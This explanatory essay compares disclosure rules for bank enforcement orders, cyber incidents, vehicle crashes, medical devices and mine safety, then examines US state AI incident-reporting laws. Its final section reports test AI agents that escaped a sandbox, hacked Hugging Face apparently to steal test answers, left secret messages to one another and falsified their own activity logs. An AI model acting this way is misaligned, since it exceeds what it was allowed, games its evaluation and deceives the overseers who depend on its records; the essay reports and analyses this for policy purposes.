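To learn what difference publication made, Kleymenova and Tomy needed a list of the orders that regulators had kept secret. Several freedom-of-information requests to the FDIC and the National Archives failed, so they used the rule about notices instead. If a regulator issued a secret order in 1987 and lifted it in 1990, the 1990 notice was public, and it named the bank, the kind of order and the original date. They found 193 such notices. They compared banks under secret orders with banks that received public ones up to 1997, following each bank from three years before its order to three years after.

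Deposits fell further when the order was public. The size of the difference depends on which banks one compares:

| Banks compared | Extra fall in deposits under a public order |
|---|---|
| All banks with orders | 7.0% |
| Banks whose orders lasted about as long | 4.8% |
| Banks of similar size in the same state | 3.2% |

Depositors with the most to lose reacted most strongly. After a public order, uninsured deposits fell by 24.9% and insured deposits by 15.0%, relative to banks without orders. Insured depositors would have got their money back anyway, so some people evidently left without working out whether they were at risk.

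In a follow-up project, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy traced the deposits that left named banks mainly to other banks in the same county and surrounding counties. Much of the banks' fear in 1985 was that panic would spread from one bank to the next, but here the neighbouring banks gained deposits. Deposits also returned to the named bank in the years after its order ended.

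Publicity still harmed the named banks. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, a 2020 version of the study found that banks under public orders were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks under secret ones. Those that failed did so almost nine months sooner, even though banks under public orders had improved their capital. Some of the failed banks might have recovered if their depositors had stayed. Others were probably beyond saving, and their earlier failure could have been cheaper for the insurance fund. The failure rates do not show how many banks belong in each group.

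### What regulators did

If regulators had kept their orders secret only because they feared runs, they should have become more reluctant to issue orders once the law forced them to publish, since each one could now frighten depositors. An agency worried about its reputation would instead want to issue more orders, and sooner, so that nobody could accuse it of having missed a failing bank. But Kleymenova and Tomy point out that an agency might also protect itself by avoiding contentious orders that could end in a lawsuit, which makes the second prediction less certain.

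In their 2019 draft, Kleymenova and Tomy found that a bank was five times as likely to receive an order in a given quarter after a 1989 law made orders public, allowing for its size, capital, bad loans and profits. Regulators also relied more on figures that outsiders could look up. Before the change, a bank with more capital than three-quarters of banks was almost as likely (0.98 times) to receive an order as a bank with less capital than three-quarters of them. Afterwards it was 0.55 times as likely. A bank with many bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few when orders were secret, and 1.81 times as likely once they were public.

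The 2020 version adds results that bear more directly on reputation. Regulators' orders grew 46% longer, contained more boilerplate, and required another 5.5 years of education to understand. These changes do little for depositors, but they may help an agency that expects critics to read its orders.

Kleymenova and Tomy also sorted counties by the number of newspapers relative to population. Compared with the secret years, regulators became 40% more likely to act in counties with more newspapers, and they acted 31% faster there. If regulators had mainly feared runs, they should have been most hesitant where the press would spread the news.

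Some of the draft's figures changed in later versions. For the 2020 version, Kleymenova and Tomy collected orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand at the National Archives. In that version, the ratio for bad loans rose from 1.48 to 1.75 instead of from 1.27 to 1.81, which is half the increase. The published article, *Observing Enforcement* (2022), keeps the main findings that regulators issued more orders, acted earlier and made more use of public data, and that the effect was stronger where newspapers circulate more. Its abstract reports a fall in uninsured deposits but gives no figure for deposits as a whole, so the range of 3.2% to 7% is best read as an early estimate.

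### Other explanations for the change

The sampling method is the weakest part of the 2019 draft. The sample includes a secret order only if a regulator lifted it after August 1989. The typical public order lasted two to three years. If secret orders lasted as long, more than half of those issued before the summer of 1986 had ended before the law took effect and left no public trace. The sample also leaves out banks that received a secret order and failed before the law changed.

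These gaps make regulators look less active in the secret years than they were, which may explain part of the fivefold rise. The gaps could also exaggerate the fall in deposits, because every bank in the secret group had survived at least until 1989. To limit the problem, Kleymenova and Tomy went back only four years before the law, and they think they caught most of the orders from that period. The orders from the archives address the problem better, because finding them did not depend on a later notice. Including them shrank the shift in the bad-loan figures, which suggests that the gaps had exaggerated it.

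The savings and loan crisis is a more obvious alternative explanation. Many banks were in trouble just after 1989, so regulators would have issued more orders under any rule. Kleymenova and Tomy controlled for each bank's financial condition. They also repeated the comparison using only public orders from 1994 to mid-1998, when the worst was over, and got similar results. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report that the findings hold after accounting for both the crisis and competition from savings and loan associations.

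Other reforms are harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in orders, because FIRREA gave regulators more power and allowed larger fines at the same time as it required them to publish. Kleymenova and Tomy checked whether closer attention from regulators explained the rise by adding two rough measures of it, one of which was a bank's distance from the regulator's field office. The effect of publication remained, but they concede that extra resources may have played some part.

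Congress then passed another banking law in 1991, which requires regulators to take specific steps as a bank's capital falls. Regulators who followed that law would have paid more attention to capital whether or not their orders were public. Comparing the secret years with 1994–98 cannot separate the effect of publishing orders from the effect of the law, because the law was in force throughout the later period. This problem affects the findings on bad loans and profits somewhat less, since the law's triggers are levels of capital, although banks with many bad loans also tend to be short of capital.

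A public-spirited regulator might also have changed in some of the same ways. In Mitchell Berlin's model, a regulator stops going easy on weak banks once it has to publish, so it would issue more orders even if it didn't care about its reputation. And if banks confide less in examiners who publish, the examiners have to rely more on publicly available figures.

Berlin's argument explains the newspaper result less well. It could be stretched to fit if banks in counties with many newspapers had more to lose from publicity and so confided less in regulators. A simpler reading is that officials act sooner when more people are likely to hear about it. The crisis and the reforms were national, so they can explain the newspaper result only if they happened to affect those counties differently.

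The study is therefore good evidence that publicity changes what regulators do, and fair evidence that reputation is part of the reason. It is weaker evidence about why the orders were secret in the first place. The best evidence on that question is still the 768 letters, which suggest that the banks were the reason.

### Who enforces disclosure by banks

Bank supervisors don't seem to dislike disclosure in general, since one study suggests they are capable enforcers of the rules that require it. *A Tale of Two Supervisors* (Bischof, Daske and colleagues, 2022) examined banks that had to publish the same information about their risks under two sets of rules. Securities regulators enforced one set, which was part of an international accounting standard. Bank supervisors enforced the other, which was part of the Basel II agreement on bank regulation. The two sets took effect at different times.

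Banks published substantially more about their risks when the Basel rule took effect, even where the accounting standard already required those disclosures. The increase was larger in countries where the central bank supervised banks and where supervisors had more resources. It was smaller where the securities regulator was independent. Banks' shares also became easier to trade, and stayed so, but only after bank supervisors began to enforce the rule.

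The same written requirements produced different amounts of disclosure, depending on who checked compliance. Bischof and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's resources and to how well its incentives match those of the banks. The result does not rule out that bank supervisors protect themselves, because the banks were disclosing their own risks, not what examiners had said about them. A supervisor can strictly enforce risk disclosure by banks while keeping its own findings secret. But the result is evidence against the idea that closeness to an industry always makes a regulator soft on disclosure.

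### Fewer orders to publish

FIRREA requires regulators to publish formal orders, but regulators decide when a problem calls for one. They can instead handle it through a private agreement or a confidential list of matters for the bank to fix. An agency that wants less publicity can therefore issue fewer formal orders and still comply with the law.

American regulators have in fact been issuing fewer. Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell, in Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?*, counted the formal actions that the three main federal bank regulators published from 2015 to 2025. Banking Dive, a trade publication, gives the yearly averages from their data:

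| Regulator | Actions per year, 2017–19 | Actions per year, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 168 | 126 |
| OCC | 91 | 95 |
| Federal Reserve | 81 | 42 |
| All three | 341 | 263 |

The number of banks fell by about 30% between 2015 and 2025, which could explain much of the overall decline in enforcement actions. But it cannot explain the size of the decline at the Federal Reserve, where enforcement actions fell by almost half while the number of banks it supervises fell by only 16%. The OCC's average depends on an unexplained spike in 2024.

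Klein and Connell found that the number of actions did not swing with the party in power. Each of the three agencies averaged fewer actions a year under the heads President Biden appointed than under their immediate predecessors. This slow decline under both parties is hard to attribute to one administration's friendliness to banks.

The drop in 2025 was sharper. *Severe enforcement action terminations reach 6-year high in 2025* (Dela Cruz and Shahbaz, 2026) reports that new severe orders fell to a record low that year. Regulators also ended 62 severe orders, the most since 2019, when they ended 77. *The Regulatory Paradox*, an article by Klaros, a consultancy that advises banks, counts only actions involving money-laundering rules. Its count fell from 40 in 2024 to 9 in 2025.

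Regulators openly wanted at least some of this fall. Matthew Bisanz, a lawyer at Mayer Brown (2026), attributes it to a "strong shift" toward acting on material financial harm and away from punishing technical lapses. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC wrote that approach into a rule. Under it, a practice counts as "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from prudent standards and either has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or puts the insurance fund at material risk (Mondaq, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*). The rule also sets a stricter standard for the private warnings that examiners give before an order, and the OCC can now lift an order once a bank has complied with most of it.

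Dropping trivial cases is a respectable reason to issue fewer orders, but banks have wanted it for years, so counts like these are poor evidence of motive. They also complicate the lesson of 1989. Issuing orders made a regulator look good then, after a wave of failures. But when an agency's leaders have promised to rein in their examiners, a short list of orders may look like success, and publishing the list will not push them to issue more.

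After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had been "too deliberative" and had kept gathering evidence instead of acting. Klein and Connell wonder whether the same is true of its supervision more widely. They doubt that the banks it supervises have become much better behaved than banks under other regulators. If those banks haven't, the Federal Reserve's examiners are either missing problems or finding them and keeping them private, and the public record doesn't show which.

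## Have safety and security regulators outside banking done the same?

The best public-interest reason for keeping a bank's troubles quiet is that the news could start a run. That reason doesn't apply to most other regulated firms, such as carmakers, because they don't fund themselves with deposits. If runs were the only reason regulators held back, those outside banking should be much more open. But officials in any field may fear blame, and any industry can lobby. Some fields also have their own public-interest reasons for withholding information. For example, a company that describes a security hole in its network may help the next attacker.

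### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

In March 2022 the United States enacted the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires organisations in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours, to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The duty begins only when CISA has issued a rule defining who must report and which attacks count, and more than four years after the Act became law, it has not begun.

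In April 2024, CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule that it estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) describes the delays that followed. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026, citing the volume of comments and a wish to streamline the rule. It planned public meetings for the spring, but a lapse in its parent department's funding delayed them until June, when more than 1,200 people took part. CISA then set a September target, which it also missed. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, and the rule was still under review in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National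 Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

The objections at the June meetings were mostly about cost and overlap. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, report that many speakers wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations, and several warned that a loose definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports. Speakers also complained about duplicate reporting. The law excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already sent another federal agency a substantially similar report on a similar timetable, but CISA's proposal named no existing rule that would qualify. Some speakers also warned that by gathering details of many companies' systems and unrepaired flaws in one place, CISA would create a valuable target for thieves.

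Little of this looks like reluctance to expose weak firms. Congress had already exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests and barred regulators from basing enforcement on their contents, so very few people would learn of a company's weakness from a report. CISA also doesn't license or examine most of these companies, and has less reason than a bank supervisor to fear blame when one of them fails.

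CISA seems to want the information, too. When speakers urged it to narrow the rule, it asked them for exact wording and made no promises. In November 2026 it added more detailed questions to the form companies can already use to report voluntarily. Fein and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on compliance, expect the main requirements to survive largely intact. Concerns about cost and duplication explain the delay better than any wish to hide bad news, though the firms that would have to report raised them most forcefully. The delay does harm whatever its cause, because CISA plans to use the reports to warn other likely targets and for now depends largely on companies that choose to report.

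### Cyberattacks on public companies

A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires listed companies to tell investors the nature, scope and timing of any material cyberattack, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies must use Form 8-K, the form for urgent company news. DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) explains that they have four business days from deciding that the attack is material. They can wait longer if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

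In May 2025 five banking and securities trade associations petitioned the SEC to rescind this requirement. One of them was the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), whose *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) argues that the rule puts companies that have already been attacked at greater risk and undermines the SEC's own goal of protecting investors. The first point has some merit, because four days after a company grasps how serious an attack is, its engineers may still be trying to get the intruders out. Criminals have also tried to use the rule as leverage. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although the rule was not yet in force.

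The same associations tried again in April 2026. Free Writings (2026) reports that they asked the SEC to repeal, or failing that to narrow, both the incident requirement and a companion provision, Item 106, which makes companies describe each year how they manage cyber risk. They were responding to an invitation from the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who had opened a general review of disclosure rules that January. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins argues that the rules overwhelm investors with unimportant information. That complaint is worth testing against Item 106, which applies whether or not anything has gone wrong, but it is a poor argument against the incident requirement, which already covers only material incidents.

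The incident requirement has so far remained in force. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, written in September 2026, still lists it among companies' current duties. DLA Piper notes that the petitioners' concerns match those that two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already expressed.

This dispute resembles the one over bank enforcement orders in 1985, when banks also warned that publicity would do damage. If the SEC repeals the requirement, it is unlikely to be protecting itself, because it does not inspect most listed companies' computer security and a break-in is weak evidence of how well it does its work. Industry pressure and a general preference for lighter regulation would be more plausible reasons.

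Speakers at CISA's meetings named the SEC's rule among those that CISA should harmonise with its own. Avoiding duplication is a weaker reason to do so than it looks, because reports to CISA are confidential. A company that filed only with CISA would save some paperwork but also keep the attack from its shareholders.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake but need an attentive driver. At first, companies had 24 hours to report, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Unlike CISA, NHTSA publishes most of what it receives.

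Some people expected the Trump administration to scrap the order, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalls. NHTSA loosened it instead. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, gives companies five days to report a crash if the system was switched on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash did one of the following:

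- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- set off an air bag
- left a vehicle needing a tow, if the automated vehicle was a driverless one

Companies must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly. They can leave out some that cause $1,000 of damage or less, but not if their own car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

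NHTSA said it wanted to keep the safety benefits while "reducing unnecessary burdens". Sedgwick (2025) describes the amendment as part of a wider plan to speed up the spread of automated vehicles and keep the United States competitive with China. The extra four days matter little for finding defects, since an investigation takes far longer. Dropping tow-aways for driver-assistance systems matters more, because companies no longer have to report those crashes to NHTSA unless they meet another condition.

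The more serious limit on what the public learns predates the amendment. A company can ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS/ADS Technologies* (2023) listed the same three items two years before the amendment.

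When a car using driver assistance hits a parked truck, the public record may show the make of the car and the worst injury, but not which software was running, whether the system was meant for that road or how the crash unfolded. A researcher can count such crashes but can't tell whether a software update made them rarer. The problem came up again in November 2026, when Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported newly identified deaths and questioned how much the public could learn from redacted federal records.

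Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, sent to the agency in May 2026, argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. It also points out that a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, and may not get notice if it doesn't collect crash data from its cars. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars at the time to evaluate the system's performance, but had not set up the programme to send crash data.

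Officially, the redactions protect companies from competitors more than from embarrassment. A company with an excellent safety record can claim them as easily as one with a poor record. They rest on general trade secret law, which NHTSA cannot waive, although it can reject a company's claim. Carmakers have a better case than banks for keeping information from competitors, because a company may invest less in new software if others can study its failures for free. That justifies hiding design details, but not the fact that a car drove through a red light.

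NHTSA itself does not act as if it fears bad news about this industry. In July 2026 it wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) discusses this letter alongside a package of measures NHTSA announced about three weeks later to help the industry. One measure allows the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. That decision could change NHTSA's incentives, because a bad Zoox crash would now raise questions about the permission as well as the car. The crash-reporting order runs until April 2028, and in 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports.

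### Medical device malfunctions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further than any of these agencies by keeping a large set of safety reports out of public view on its own initiative. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. These reports go into a public database that doctors and researchers can search. But from the late 1990s, the FDA let makers of certain devices report familiar problems in bulk, on periodic spreadsheets that did not go into the database.

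Few people outside the agency knew about this until March 2019, when Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News described it in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*. At least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. A surgeon who checked the public database before choosing a stapler would have found 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden files held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

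The FDA ended the programme that June and released about 5.7 million of the old reports. It had begun winding down parts of the programme earlier, but it took the final step within four months of the press coverage. Under a replacement it introduced in 2018, manufacturers can still combine similar malfunctions in a quarterly summary. The summaries go into the public database, and deaths and serious injuries need individual reports.

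The FDA cited efficiency, saying its staff did not need to read thousands of nearly identical accounts of a problem they already understood. That justifies accepting summaries but not hiding them, as the later release of the files showed. Security cannot explain the secrecy either, because reports of a stapler's misfires do not help anyone attack it.

Of the four cases, this one looks most like protection of weak firms, at least in its effect, because the devices with the most malfunctions to report benefited most. It is harder to say whether officials intended this. The FDA decides which devices may be sold, so a long public list of failures could have reflected badly on it. But it might have built the same system just to save staff time, without thinking about who else relied on the database.

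### What publicity adds

People were bound to learn something from the published stapler files, because the files had been secret. It is less obvious that publicity matters when the facts are already on a government website, and American mining provides an unusually good test of whether it does.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) put that section into effect. Listed companies that operate mines must include their safety violations in regular reports to investors. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, they must also file a Form 8-K within four business days. This information was already public, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration had published such records online since 2000,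 typically within a day of an inspection.

In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) asked whether repeating the records in financial reports made mines safer. They compared mines owned by listed companies with mines owned by others. Both groups had the same inspectors and safety law, but only the listed companies had to give the records to investors. If both groups had become safer at the same rate, the new duty would probably have made no difference.

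They found that citations and injuries both fell at the listed companies' mines relative to other mines. The published abstract gives no figures, but the 2016 draft, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, reports falls of 11% in citations per hour of inspection and 13% in injuries. Its citation sample covers 2,726 of the listed companies' mines and 23,533 others from 2002 to 2013. The extra safety also lowered miners' hourly output at the listed companies' coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

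Two findings make it less likely that inspectors produced part of this result by going easier on a mine once a citation could hurt its owner's share price. If they had been downgrading serious violations to minor ones, which companies do not have to disclose, minor citations should have risen, but they did not. Injuries also fell, which is hard to explain by lenient inspections. However, mines report their own injuries, so some of that fall could be underreporting.

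Another possible cause is that public anger after the explosion put more pressure on listed companies. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups reacted alike to a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The groups had also followed similar trends before 2010, so the evidence that the filings themselves made the difference is fairly strong.

The old website was public but hard to use. It listed violations mine by mine, often under a subsidiary's name, and the average company in the study owned about 24 mines. Investors reacted once the record appeared in a company's own filings. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when companies filed a Form 8-K about an imminent danger. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as when the order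 appeared only on the website.

NHTSA's crash files and the FDA's database are public in much the same way as the mining records were before 2010. Someone has to find them and know how to add them up, so an agency can publish everything it has and still put little pressure on a weak firm.

The mining result also bears on the SEC's cyber rule, which uses the same Form 8-K. It suggests that investors' attention can push managers to fix problems, and that repealing the rule would remove some of that pressure. But announcing a break-in can add to the danger in a way that announcing an unsafe mine roof does not, because intruders still in the company's systems may read the announcement. This is a good reason to let the company withhold technical details or wait until the intruders are out.

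## What happened when US state AI laws met their first major incident?

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in five days after the victim disclosed it. The state office that collects incident reports later said that SB 53 had not required a report.

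### What companies must report in California

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. It also covers companies based outside California, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. However, the Act's fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law without risking that fine. For a large developer, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

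An event is a critical safety incident if it fits at least one of four categories:

- Stolen weights: someone gets into, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a death or injury results. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
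- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

A catastrophic risk must involve a large number of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

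Under SB 53's stolen-weights category, a developer does not have to report a theft until someone is hurt, even if thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in the world. The Act's protections for employees who report dangers use a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers stolen weights that lead to a loss of property, but that definition does not govern what companies must tell the state.

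A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15-day report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend the report but doesn't have to.

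The Office of Emergency Services (OES) must read developers' reports. Members of the public can also file reports, but OES may choose whether to read them. SB 53 exempts all these reports from the California Public Records Act, so nobody can use the Act to obtain them. OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 does not require anyone to notify the people or companies affected by an incident.

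From 2027, OES will send the governor and the legislature an anonymised yearly report. It must give only aggregated information and leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Very few companies train models this large, so even a brief description of an incident could identify the developer. OES may therefore publish little more than a count of incidents.

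California could also stop receiving some reports. OES may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with SB 53 even if it sends nothing to the state.

The legislature said in the Act's opening findings that officials need timely reports to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks". But only the deception category in the definition could give them an early warning, and that category has the most conditions.

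### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law, SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), suggests this by grouping them under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally took a markedly different approach, but according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of Illinois's SB 315 as substantially the same as those of the other two laws.

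The main differences in incident reporting are the dates and deadlines:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
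| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

The New York date comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Illinois details come from the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

New York's deadline is also harder to delay. The 72 hours begin when a developer decides that a critical safety incident has happened, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that spends a month working out what its model did could argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

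New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million. Its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, can write rules to fill in the law's details. OES has no comparable power over California's reporting threshold. The governor's office has said that SB 53 was designed to be updated, but the Department of Technology does not have to consider what counts as a critical safety incident in its yearly review.

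Illinois added a requirement for annual independent audits, and its bill still passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois only speed up reporting of events that would also qualify in California.

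### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, including at least one unreleased model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or to attack a real company.

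Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agent was its own. Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It found no evidence that the agents had opened any customer content other than five datasets, which seemed connected with hacking tests.

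In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. The governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 on July 6, three days before the first recorded action.

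### Did OpenAI have to report it?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through SB 53's four categories soon after OpenAI's announcement. The stolen-weights category requires a death or injury, and there was none. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the phrase, which SB 53 does not define. But the loss-of-control category also requires a death or injury.

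The catastrophe category did not apply either, because the harm was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The models' behavior did fit the definition, since they had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had evaded their developer's control. Either behavior would have been enough if the harm had met the threshold.

That left deception, which Arnold and Llerena split into three conditions. One was that the models used deception against OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. They may have, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But they may have used every means they could find without hiding anything, and in July nobody outside the company could tell which. The falsified logs that METR and Redwood later described make this condition much easier to meet. Forged log entries might also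 have made Norwell's drug-ordering agent reportable.

The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to mean that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the wording excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably fell outside this exclusion.

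They think the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. A model that can hack without human help could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements make AI models capable of more damage. A break-in with limited losses is also far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

However, there is a reasonable case that the attack showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and the fact that models started one unprompted is a reason to think a worse one is more likely. SB 53 sets no method or baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer and the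 state could disagree in good faith.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether any of the state laws covered the incident. They also objected that, under the deception category, a developer must report to the state only after establishing that its model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has grown, even though officials need the report to find out whether those things are true.

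California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) was more certain. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was plainly right about three of the categories. His certainty is harder to justify for the deception category, because METR and Redwood had not yet published what they found in the logs. OES may have known more than the public, since OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Even so, the statement gave other developers reason to think they would not have to report a similar escape.

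OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because AI companies lose laptops and fall for fraudulent emails like any other business, and the state would learn nothing about catastrophic risk from reports of those incidents. But in this case OpenAI's own models were the attackers, and a duty to report attacks by a company's own models would be much narrower than a duty to report every cybersecurity incident.

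Such a duty probably wouldn't overwhelm OES. According to a lawsuit California filed in November, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported that many incidents, OES would have about 400 short reports to read.

OES did not choose the threshold and could not have lowered it. It also had little reason of its own to protect OpenAI, because it does not license AI companies or approve their models.

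### What a report would have added

Even if the break-in had met SB 53's reporting threshold, OpenAI's report could have been very short. By July 21, OpenAI had already published more than the law requires. SB 53 would not have made OpenAI answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena say its announcement left open, such as how long it took to notice the breach, whether similar incidents had given it earlier warning, and how quickly it alerted those affected.

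The outside investigation left some of the same gaps. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore explain a good deal about the agents' actions but much less about the company's. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

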